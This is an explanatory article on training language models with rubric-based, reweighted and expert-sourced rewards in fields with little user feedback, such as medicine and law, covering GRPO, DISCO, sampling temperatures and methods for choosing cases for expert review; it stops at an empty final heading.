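# Rubric-based and expert-sourced rewards for specialised domains with little feedback

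## Why specialised fields give little feedback, and how feedback becomes a reward

A large language model gains its general abilities by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on judgements of its answers, so that it responds usefully to a question instead of just continuing the text. Some of these judgements come from paid annotators. Others come from users of the finished product, who click a thumbs-down, correct a draft, complain, or rephrase a question and ask it again. Feedback that arises from ordinary use of a deployed model is called organic feedback. It costs the developer almost nothing and covers what people actually ask.

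Organic feedback from users is common in some fields and rare in others. A programmer who gets broken code from an assistant usually finds out within a minute and complains. A tenant who gets a wrong account of the notice period in her lease may find out six months later in court, and by then she will not go back to rate the answer. Clinical medicine, law and specialist finance are sparse domains, meaning fields where little organic feedback exists or where users cannot judge the answers. Errors in these fields tend to be serious, which gives developers more reason to want a training signal.

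### From preferences to a reward

The best-known way to train on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with pairs. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual formulation the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

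P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance that people prefer A is 73%. When A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The language model under training, known as the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, so a limited number of human choices can be used to score a very large number of them. However, the policy also trains on every mistake in the reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that preference-based reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length, formatting and annotator biases. With few comparisons from a field, a reward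 model has little else to learn from. For example, if the longer answer won in most of a handful of tax comparisons, the reward model may learn mostly to prefer longer answers to tax questions.

For the reinforcement learning step, Gunjal and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer i gets a reward r_i, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

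A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, a model might write four answers to a question about two drugs that interact, and these might receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.22 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update raises the probability of the two better answers and lowers that of the two worse ones, with the strongest push on the answers whose rewards are furthest from the mean. Groups are larger in practice, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt.

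Under this formula, an answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce exactly the same advantages as the four above. If those differences of a hundredth are noise in the scoring, the policy trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

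When every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward's difference from the group mean is zero, so the group adds nothing to the update. A reward is sparse when it is zero or identical for most sampled answers, which typically happens when the task is too hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains no success about 85% of the time (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85), and the computation spent on that group is wasted.

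A sparse reward is a different problem from a sparse domain. Competition mathematics has many answer keys, but a weak model may earn zero on nearly every problem. In legal drafting, a reward model can give every memo a different score, so the reward is not sparse, but lawyers may never have compared two memos of that kind. Easier problems, larger groups or partial credit can relieve a sparse reward, but they do not provide the missing knowledge of what a good memo looks like.

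### Where the feedback runs out

A specialised field can give little feedback because few people ask questions about it, few of those people react to the answers, or those who do react cannot tell a right answer from a plausible but wrong one.

The first two shortages multiply quickly. Suppose an assistant handles a million conversations, 0.5% of them fall in the field of interest, and users rate 1% of those. That leaves 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 50 ratings. Both percentages are illustrative assumptions, and no public study seems to report rating rates by field. Most of the 50 ratings would be praise. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that thumbs-up made up 86% of explicit feedback in a sample of rated ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, the 50 ratings would include about seven complaints to learn from. The approval rate would also have a margin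 of error of about ten percentage points either way, too wide to show whether a new version of the model had improved modestly.

Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academic economists, studied what people use assistants for by having automated classifiers label one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations. By July 2025, practical guidance accounted for roughly 29% of use, and writing and information-seeking for 24% each. The topic list includes an entry for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, but none for law or finance. In the results by occupation, lawyers are in the same group as teachers and health workers because privacy rules required broad categories.

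Anthropic's Economic Index matches each conversation with its assistant Claude to a task in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The index's first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), found that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of queries, while physicians' tasks saw relatively little use. Computer and mathematical tasks still made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025, according to the index's January edition (Anthropic, 2026). That edition counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks, of which the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. For February 2026, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives 35% for computer and mathematical tasks, with the top ten tasks down to 19%. Usage has spread out somewhat, but a long list of specialised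 tasks still shares the rest.

These figures have two limitations. First, a conversation that matches a profession's task need not come from a member of that profession. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians, but many others probably come from people planning their own diet. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that weekend use shifts away from business correspondence and slide decks and towards medical questions, investment advice and emotional support, which looks more like people asking for themselves than like doctors and analysts at work. Tax questions on 14 April reached eight times their average daily share in May, but this is weaker evidence because accountants are busy that week too. Second, the ChatGPT study and the first Economic Index paper both leave out business accounts. They therefore miss staff at hospitals and law firms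 with such accounts, who may be the users whose corrections would be most valuable.

Feedback can be inadequate even in a field with many conversations, such as health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, which comes to billions of messages a week. A service of that size can collect many ratings on health even if only a tiny fraction of users react, and the same is true of law to a lesser degree. With a hundred million conversations, the calculation above gives 5,000 ratings instead of 50. Scale can make up for few conversations and few ratings, but it doesn't give patients a physician's ability to judge the answers.

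The inability to judge is therefore the hardest shortage to fix. Suppose several users compare the same two answers, and each independently picks the correct one with probability q. If q is 0.7, the expected lead of the correct answer reaches two standard errors after about 21 votes. If q is 0.55, that takes about 400. At 0.5, no number of votes is enough. A fluent, confident error may well push q below 0.5 for laypeople, and then more votes only make the wrong answer look better established. The problem is worse for organic ratings, which rarely cover the same pair of answers twice.

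Inferring satisfaction from a user's next message instead of a click gives more data but also more noise. Chatterji and colleagues did this with an automated classifier and compared its labels with those of human annotators on 149 messages. The annotators hardly agreed with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier's kappa against the annotators' most common label was 0.14. After an explicit thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to label the follow-up message good as bad. The annotators did not see the assistant's answers, partly because judging them accurately can require a specialist. The labels also measure only whether the user was pleased, which in a field with little feedback is only loosely related to whether the answer was right.

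Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a reward model's accuracy in everyday conversation and in expert fields. Such a comparison would test the same model on response pairs of similar difficulty from general chat, medicine, law and finance. It would need pairs already ranked by specialists in each field, which domains with little feedback lack.

The closest evidence comes only from medicine. Gunjal and colleagues took roughly 3,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. For each prompt, they paired a practitioner-approved answer with a version altered by controlled edits, and counted how often language models of various sizes gave the approved answer the higher score. Every model did better when given a list of criteria specific to the prompt, and the smaller models gained most. So models that score medical answers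 without such criteria miss differences that matter. But the test used general language models prompted to give a score, rather than reward models trained on preferences, and it included no everyday questions for comparison. Accuracy may plausibly drop from general to expert fields, but the size of any drop is unknown.

### The limits of answer keys

In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of this trouble. A program compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no annotators, reward model or user opinions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes how its success in mathematics and code exposed a "verification gap" in open-ended tasks, where no program can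 determine correctness automatically.

Replies in medical consultations are hard to score against a reference answer. Suppose a man writes that he has had chest pain since the morning. A good reply might tell him to call an ambulance, ask whether the pain spreads to his arm, and warn him not to drive, but it could do so in many wordings and orders, and no reference string covers them all. A reply could also name the right diagnosis but do harm by suggesting that he wait until Monday, and it would still get full marks if it were only compared with a stored diagnosis.

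The legal memo's conclusion is often close to a yes or a no, such as "the clause is probably enforceable", so if the reward checked only the conclusion, a policy could earn it about half the time by guessing. A client pays for the rest of the memo, which explains which authorities apply in the jurisdiction, what the other side will argue, and which missing fact could reverse the conclusion. Developers also can't rely on the outcome of the dispute to judge the memo, because a lawsuit takes years, most disputes settle, and a badly advised client sometimes wins.

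Some parts of specialised work can be checked exactly. A program can verify a dosage calculation or confirm that a cited case exists, and exam questions in medicine and law come with answer keys. Training on these parts is worthwhile, but it does not reward most of what separates a good consultation from a poor one, and optimisation may erode qualities that the reward does not measure.

Developers have three main ways to make up for missing feedback. They can give the ratings they already have from a rare field more weight in training, though this may magnify any errors in those ratings. They can pay specialists for judgements, but specialists' time is expensive, so developers have to choose which cases to send them. Or they can put the specialists' standards into a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, usually written for one prompt. Another language model, the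 grader, applies the rubric to every answer the policy samples. Gunjal and colleagues observe that exact-answer checking is a rubric with one criterion. The criteria may come from experts or from a language model that imitates them. With a language model, a developer can produce thousands of criteria for fields where users have left almost no usable ratings.

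## Rebalancing the feedback that already exists

The easiest remedy for scarce feedback is to make the existing feedback count for more. In the earlier example of a million conversations, users left 10,000 ratings, and only 50 of them, or 0.5% of the total, came from the field of interest. A reward model could get all 50 wrong with little effect on its average loss. A developer can correct this imbalance by giving those ratings more weight, but the model still has only 50 ratings from that field to learn from.

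### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling means drawing examples from the rare domain more often during training. Reweighting means drawing them at their natural rate but multiplying their loss, or in reinforcement learning their reward, by a larger weight. The simplest weight is 1/p, where p is the domain's share of the data. The field's 50 ratings then get a weight of 200 each and the other 9,950 a weight of about 1.005, so the two groups influence training equally.

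Full equality is often too strong. Tempered sampling offers settings in between. If domain i has n_i examples, training draws from it with probability

p_i(τ) = n_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j n_j^(1/τ)

At a temperature τ of 1, each domain is sampled in proportion to its share of the data. As τ grows, all domains approach being sampled equally often. Common temperatures are 2, 3.3 and 5, according to *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025).

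Unequal weights make the overall average less precise, and the effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. If 9,950 of the developer's 10,000 ratings have a relative weight of 1 and the other 50 have a weight of 199, the weights sum to 19,900 and their squares sum to 1,990,000. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives an n_eff of 199.

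| Temperature | Share of draws from the field | Appearances of each field rating in 10,000 draws | Effective sample size if weights produce the same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 13 | about 5,700 |
| 5 | 25.8% | 52 | about 720 |
| very large | 50% | 100 | 199 |

All 50 ratings within the field have the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the formula. The field's own effective sample size is therefore 50 at every temperature.

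Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that doubling an example's loss is equivalent to drawing it twice as often when each update uses the whole dataset. The two methods differ in real training, which uses small random batches. With reweighting, about 85% of 32-rating batches contain no ratings from the field, and when one does appear, its weight of 199 makes the update change abruptly. With resampling, the field's ratings appear steadily and have ordinary weight.

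Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation, pairing English–Czech (56 million sentence pairs) with English–Romanian (600,000). The variance of gradient sizes between batches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling. The model learned faster with resampling but also overfitted sooner. In a run that paired Romanian with French, temperatures of 3 and 5 led the model to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. They therefore began at a temperature of 5 and dropped to 1 halfway through. Compared with using natural shares throughout, this raised scores on the low-resource languages by 3.1 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and lowered scores on the high-resource languages by 0.2. The robotics paper instead raised the temperature from 1 to 5, so the best order may depend on the data.

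### DISCO: weighting domains in reinforcement learning

GRPO compares answers only within the group sampled for one prompt, so it doesn't adjust for how many prompts each domain contributes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this causes in *DISCO Balances the Scales* and proposed a correction, Domain-Informed Self-Consistency Policy Optimization.

The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters, trained on 4,000 prompts from four domains: film-review sentiment, mathematics, factual questions and school science. An answer earned 1 if it exactly matched the key and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 prompts from each domain, the model averaged 46.74% across five test sets. With 3,000 prompts from one domain and about 333 from each of the others, the average was less than one percentage point lower, between 45.80% and 46.43% depending on which domain dominated. All four domains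 have answer keys, and none is an expert field.

DISCO multiplies every reward by a weight that depends on the domain's share p of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried three formulas, which give these values (with natural logarithms) for their skewed datasets:

| Domain weight | Domain with 75% of prompts | Domain with 8.3% of prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + 1/p) | 0.85 | 2.57 | 3.0 |
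| [log(1 + 1/p)]² | 0.72 | 6.60 | 9.2 |
| 1/p | 1.33 | 12.05 | 9.0 |

The plain logarithm cuts the dominant domain's share of the total weight from 75% to about half, while the squared logarithm and 1/p cut it to about a quarter. Zhou and colleagues present 1/p as the most aggressive of the three, but at these frequencies the squared logarithm upweights the rare domain just as strongly. The two differ much only for far rarer domains. For the field with 0.5% of the ratings, the ratios would be roughly 8 for the plain logarithm, 58 for the squared logarithm and 199 for 1/p.

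Because the standard GRPO formula removes the scale of the rewards, a domain weight w cancels out:

(w·r_i − w·mean) / (w·standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

DISCO therefore drops the division and uses w·(r_i − mean) as the advantage. If one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is 0.75 without a weight and 1.93 with a weight of 2.57. The standard formula would give 1.73 in both cases.

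DISCO also has a difficulty weight, 1/(SC + ε), where SC is the share of correct answers in the group and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε and the domain weight, a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − SC)/SC and a wrong one has −1. In a group of four, a single correct answer gets +3, while three correct answers get +0.33 each. The weight therefore reinforces rare successes on hard prompts most strongly. If no answer is correct, all advantages are still zero, so the weight cannot fix a sparse reward.

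Zhou and colleagues compared the formulas on three models. On average, the plain logarithm beat its square by 1.27 points and 1/p by 0.97. Most of that lead came from one model, LLaMA3.2-1B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three formulas scored within 0.12 points of each other. They then compared the logarithmic version with plain GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and a normalisation for length but adds no weights. The figures are average accuracies in per cent over the four skewed datasets.

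| Model | Plain GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.17 | 47.14 | 47.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.97 | 64.85 | 64.91 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 44.28 | 44.45 | 44.60 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 26.29 | 25.97 | 27.94 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14B, 2.7B active) | 65.40 | 64.35 | 65.79 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36.46 | 36.25 | 40.86 |

DISCO had the highest average on five of the six models, but it led the better baseline by less than half a point on two of them. These averages also slightly overstate its performance, because Zhou and colleagues used the same test scores to choose the logarithm. The one large gain, on Qwen3-0.6B, came mostly from rare domains. When factual questions dominated the training data, accuracy rose from 57.90% to 82.60% on film reviews and from 22.34% to 35.70% on the harder mathematics set. When mathematics dominated, however, DISCO did worse than plain GRPO on grade-school problems,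 scoring 55.20% against 58.91%.

The domain weight seems to contribute little to the improvement. Used alone, it changed the average by −0.26, +0.02 and +0.69 points relative to plain GRPO on the three models in the ablation. On LLaMA3.2-1B, the difficulty weight alone reached 27.88%, close to the full method's 27.94%. The combination clearly beat both individual weights only on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhou and colleagues did not include Qwen3-0.6B, the model with the largest gain, in that ablation, so it is unclear which weight produced that gain.

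### When a domain's share of prompts is the wrong measure

DISCO counts prompts, but a domain's influence also depends on how many answers are used in the update and how long they are. Developers often discard groups in which all answers earn the same reward, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) points out that this removes more data from harder domains, where successes are rarer. Some domains also produce finished answers faster than others. *Apriel-Reasoner* therefore tracks completed answers during training and samples more from any domain that is below its target.

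Length matters because many training objectives average over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, met this problem while training a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before it picks one. They first trained specialist models for mathematics, code and safety, then trained a single student to match the specialists' word choices on its own critiques. Mathematics accounted for 63.28% of the generated tokens, code for 21.96% and safety for 14.76%. Su and colleagues multiplied each domain's training signal by

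target share / observed share of tokens

With equal targets, the factors would be about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. Removing the correction lowered accuracy by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged. This effect is clearer than that of DISCO's domain weight alone, but these domains, like DISCO's, have plenty of data.

Sampling more prompts is a poor substitute when the gap in length is large. In a similar setting, *Open-MOPD* (2026) calculates that instruction following, a domain with short answers, would need 33.6 times as many prompts to reach a third of the tokens. Even then the domains would not contribute equally, because the average size of the reward per token differs between them and shrinks at different rates during training. The same could happen with one-line answers about drug doses and ten-page legal memos, so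 a developer has to measure each domain's contribution during the run.

### Learning the weights for preference data

All the weights so far depend only on an example's domain, so a careful rating and a careless click from the same field get the same weight. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learn a separate weight for each preference pair, using a small trusted set of pairs from the target domain.

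Every pair starts with a weight of 1. The method trains a reward model on the weighted pairs and measures its loss on the trusted set. It then differentiates through the training run to calculate how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed that loss. It raises the weight of pairs that would have reduced the loss, lowers the weight of pairs that would have increased it (to a minimum of zero), and continues training with the new weights.

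Driss and colleagues applied this to 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Their target was a set of pairs from science, mathematics and coding. Without weights, the reward model's loss on unseen target pairs was 0.6631. Guessing gives 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing useful in that domain. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572. Under the preference formula given earlier, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct choice rose from about 52% to 57%. This is real progress, but the model is still a weak basis for training a policy.

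The weights also helped with unreliable labels. When Driss and colleagues mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, weighting restored most of the lost performance in almost all cases. They also added 110,000 pairs labelled by a language model to 45,000 labelled by people. The unweighted mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but weighting made it better than either source.

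These gains depend on information that frequency weights don't use. The science target set held 6,796 pairs, labelled by qualified annotators or checked against correct answers, and a field with little feedback may have nothing similar. Fewer pairs may be enough. When Driss and colleagues had a fixed budget of target pairs, it was best at every budget to use 250 to learn the weights and train directly on the rest. But their smallest budget was about 1,700 pairs, so they didn't test how well 250 would do alone. Weighting also lowered the loss on a target set of "expert" prompts, but its labels were votes by Arena's users.

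The method takes a lot of compute because it repeats training many times, although a developer can do this on a small model. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters still improved reward models of up to 7 billion. A simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text also worked on votes collected outside the original sample, so it would suit a product that gathers new feedback every week.

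### Rare categories in patient messages

One direct test of rarity weights comes from medicine, on a narrower task than giving advice. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to label what patients and clinicians express in messages, such as a request for an opinion or a worry about money. The dataset has only 1,137 messages, with 8 main codes and 33 sub-codes, and many of the sub-codes are rare. The researchers trained the models by comparing correct annotations with slightly corrupted ones, and gave each message a weight based on the inverse frequency of its rarest code.

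On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this weighting alone raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.65 to 74.68. A different change, which stopped training from lowering the probability of correct annotations, raised it to 78.79 on its own. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the weights' modest effect to messages that carry several codes. A message with a rare code usually contains common ones as well, so the weight increases the influence of them all. *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) describes the same problem in satellite images with several labels, where multiplying the loss for rare classes by factors from 1.5 to 10 brought no consistent improvement.

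With all the changes combined, many rare sub-codes improved, but "build trust", which occurs 37 times, fell from 50.00 to 33.33. Fodeh and colleagues suspect that the corrupted examples pushed closely related categories too far apart, so the weights may not have caused the drop. Scores for such rare categories are also unstable. One sub-code with 13 occurrences rose from 66.67 to 85.71, a score that three correct labels and one error would be enough to produce.

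### Repetition and amplified errors

Rebalancing changes how much the model learns from each example, but it adds no information about cases that nobody rated. If none of the 50 ratings concerns a drug interaction, the model learns nothing about drug interactions from them, even with a weight of 199 on each.

Beyond some point, repetition does harm. In more than 2,000 pretraining runs, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a small body of target text with abundant general text. The number of repetitions is

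r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the target's share of training, D_total the length of the run and D_target the amount of distinct target text. Whether a model overfitted depended on r, regardless of which combination of share and dataset size produced it. The best results came at up to 15 to 20 repetitions, compared with a rule of thumb of about four when a model trains on nothing but the repeated data. General text evidently delays memorisation. In the example of 50 ratings, a temperature of 2 stays within that range with 13 repetitions, and a temperature of 5 goes far beyond it with 52.

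This is only a rough guide, since Sedova and colleagues studied next-word prediction on at least ten million tokens of target text, and there seems to be no comparable curve for user ratings. Larger models may tolerate less repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the damage grows faster than linearly with the number of repetitions, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that short trial runs can hide the problem. At a temperature of 5, a trial a tenth as long as the full run would use each of the 50 ratings about five times and could show no sign of harm.

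Changing the weights during training can limit overfitting. In *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024) trained small models for several specialised targets, including legal text. When each domain had only 30 or 100 million tokens, fixed weights consistently led to overfitting. Their method raised a domain's weight only while its gradients pointed in the same direction as those of the target text. Once the model had learned a domain, that domain's gradients shrank and training shifted to others. Another option is to define the field more broadly. Sedova and colleagues got a loss of 2.33 from a wider selection of good documents, compared with 2.80 from repeating the best 1% many times. A developer with few ratings on commercial leases might do better to include ratings on contracts in general than to repeat the lease ratings fifty times.

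Repeating prompts does less harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy writes new answers each time. DISCO's rare domains had only about 333 prompts each, but an answer key graded every new answer correctly. For a consultation or a legal memo, the grade would come from a reward model trained on only a few comparisons. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy or learned rewards. DISCO's difficulty weight could be risky with such rewards. If a group of 16 contains only wrong answers and the reward model marks one as correct, that answer gets an advantage of 15 before any domain weight, compared with 3.9 under plain GRPO.

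Inverse-frequency weighting also gives wrong ratings more influence. If 5 of the 50 ratings are wrong, they make up 0.05% of the training signal at natural frequency and 5% with inverse-frequency weights. If the errors are random, the other 45 ratings may outweigh them. But if patients tend to prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, the errors share that bias, and a higher weight trains the model to reassure.

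### When rebalancing is enough

Rebalancing can be enough when the rare domain's feedback is accurate and varied, and the model performs poorly there mainly because other domains supply far more data. Bookkeeping software might be a good case, because users can see when an account fails to balance, and a large product could collect several thousand of their corrections. A moderate weight, such as DISCO's logarithm or a temperature of 2, is then a sensible first attempt because it takes almost no extra work.

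The developer also needs enough ratings to check the result. Fifty were too few to detect a modest improvement, and holding out half for testing leaves only 25. If performance on a larger held-out set rises with the weight and then falls while the training loss keeps dropping, the model has begun to memorise, and only new examples will help. If the users could not judge the answers, even a good score on held-out ratings is weak evidence that the answers are good, and the developer has to pay for judgements from people who can judge them.

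## Choosing which cases experts should judge

A developer who pays for expert judgements usually has far more answers than the experts can read. Suppose a legal assistant has written 10,000 answers about commercial leases, and the budget covers 100 judgements by lawyers. If 2% of the answers concern break clauses, which let a tenant leave early, then a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average. About 13% of the time, it contains none (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Developers use selection rules to try to learn more from the same 100 judgements.

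### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. For the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, the number from stratum h should be proportional to

N_h × σ_h

where N_h is the size of the stratum and σ_h is the standard deviation of the judgements within it. If 5% of the 9,800 routine answers are wrong and 40% of the 200 break-clause answers are, this gives 96 judgements to the routine answers and 4 to break clauses. Four judgements teach a model very little, so a developer who wants training data might choose 70 and 30 instead. In an estimate of the overall error rate, each routine judgement would then stand for 140 answers and each break-clause judgement for about 7.

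Stratification covers only the differences the developer thought of. If the assistant makes mistakes on leases signed before a change in the law, and nobody recorded the signing dates, the lawyers will see those errors only by chance. The draw within each stratum is also random, so in roughly 66 of the 70 routine judgements the lawyers would merely confirm a correct answer.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

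Another rule sends experts the cases on which a model is least sure. If a grader gives probability p that an answer is acceptable, its uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An expert's yes/no verdict provides an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of a yes is 0.5 and 0.29 bits when it is 0.95, so experts' judgements are more informative on cases where the verdict is hard to predict. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs of answers by querying those whose rewards differ least. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) updates its estimates of answer quality as labels come in and uses the new estimates to pick the next pairs.

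Sending experts the cases where a model reports low confidence misses confident errors. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), a language model predicted the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the description contained no information about the weighting, the model's predictions were poor, but its confidence averaged 90.9. When the description was highly informative, its predictions were almost exact and its confidence averaged 14.8. Sending the low-confidence cases to an expert would have worked no better than choosing cases at random.

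The rule also wastes money on questions that experts themselves dispute. Lawyers may split evenly on whether a landlord's refusal was reasonable, and a tenth opinion won't settle it. Lail therefore splits total uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + the model's ignorance of where the experts stand

Further labels reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 people, by adding labels to a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing them by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the statistical model hardly improved on counting. The model might do better where the grader knows some topics much better than others, which was not the case here.

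A developer can also have several graders judge each case and send experts the ones on which the graders disagree. This catches some confident errors by individual graders but misses errors they all share, such as when they have all learned the same outdated rule on break clauses. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts may be close to copies of one another, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

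Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, compared these rules on the preferences of simulated users. A small model predicted which of two answers each user would prefer, and three larger models gave second opinions. The researchers could replace 20% of the predictions with the true labels. Their own rule picks the comparisons with the largest expected squared error:

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

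Here p is the small model's probability that the user prefers answer A, and μ is the larger models' average. If p is 0.9 and all three larger models give 0.3, the score is 0.57. A comparison with p = 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever μ is. Ranking by the small model's uncertainty would wrongly put the second comparison ahead of the first, and ranking by disagreement among the larger models would skip the first because all three agree on it.

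On one of the four main datasets, label quality was 81.87% without any purchased labels. Selecting cases at random raised it to 85.53%, selecting by the small model's uncertainty to 86.75%, by disagreement to 87.37% and by expected error to 90.38%. The other datasets gave similar results. A selector with access to all the true labels reached 96.75%, so even the best rule left many errors. That rule also depends on reference models with more knowledge than the model they check, which may be hard to find in a specialised field.

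### Expected harm

None of these rules takes into account how much an error matters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes that review priority should depend on the chance that an answer is wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, its impact and the cost of review. One simple way to combine these is

priority = P(wrong) × harm × P(review helps) / cost

Suppose review always helps and costs the same for every answer. An answer with a 40% chance of a clumsy summary, which has a harm of 1, has a priority of 0.4. An answer with a 5% chance of a missed notice deadline, which has a harm of 50, has a priority of 2.5, so the lawyer reviews it first.

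There is little evidence for this rule. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value left nearly the same exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of answers. Review value did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on. Somebody also has to choose the harm values. And a dangerous answer still ranks low if the model's estimated chance of error is low. At 0.1%, even the missed deadline scores only 0.05.

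Giving one group more judgements also leaves fewer for others. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a chosen tenth of their users, those users received over a third of the budget. Their label quality rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average label quality across all users fell.

### Whether selection beats a random sample

The clearest reduction in expert reviews comes from a clinical task. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model labelled the treatment histories of 136 patients and clinicians corrected the ones they reviewed. With the paper's selection method, the share of wrong labels fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 63 patients, compared with 84 when patients were ranked by the model's confidence and 112 in random order. This is an easier test than training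 a model that has to generalise to new cases, because the aim was to correct these particular records and every correction directly reduced the number of errors.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit on that test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. Their method selected the prompts with the highest entropy and then the answer pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which is the opposite of looking for near-ties. It won no more comparisons than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Some of that model's runs collapsed with random selection, and in one setting its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection but stayed level with active selection.

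Other models supplied the preference labels in this experiment, so labels were easy to obtain and the extra computing time was a serious drawback. That time matters less when each label takes a specialist half an hour. The lack of any gain in quality is more worrying, although Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and not in an expert field.

Whatever rule a developer uses to choose cases, it makes sense to keep part of the budget for a random sample. If lawyers see only doubtful answers, the error rate they find is a poor guide to the error rate in the rest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design that treats expert ratings as the quantity to estimate and model ratings as cheap supplementary measurements. The expert ratings stay in the final estimate, whereas developers often use them only to validate a grader and then discard them. The paper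 cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects. A grader may therefore need much more expert help with some aspects of an answer than with others.

### Leaving the remaining cases to a model

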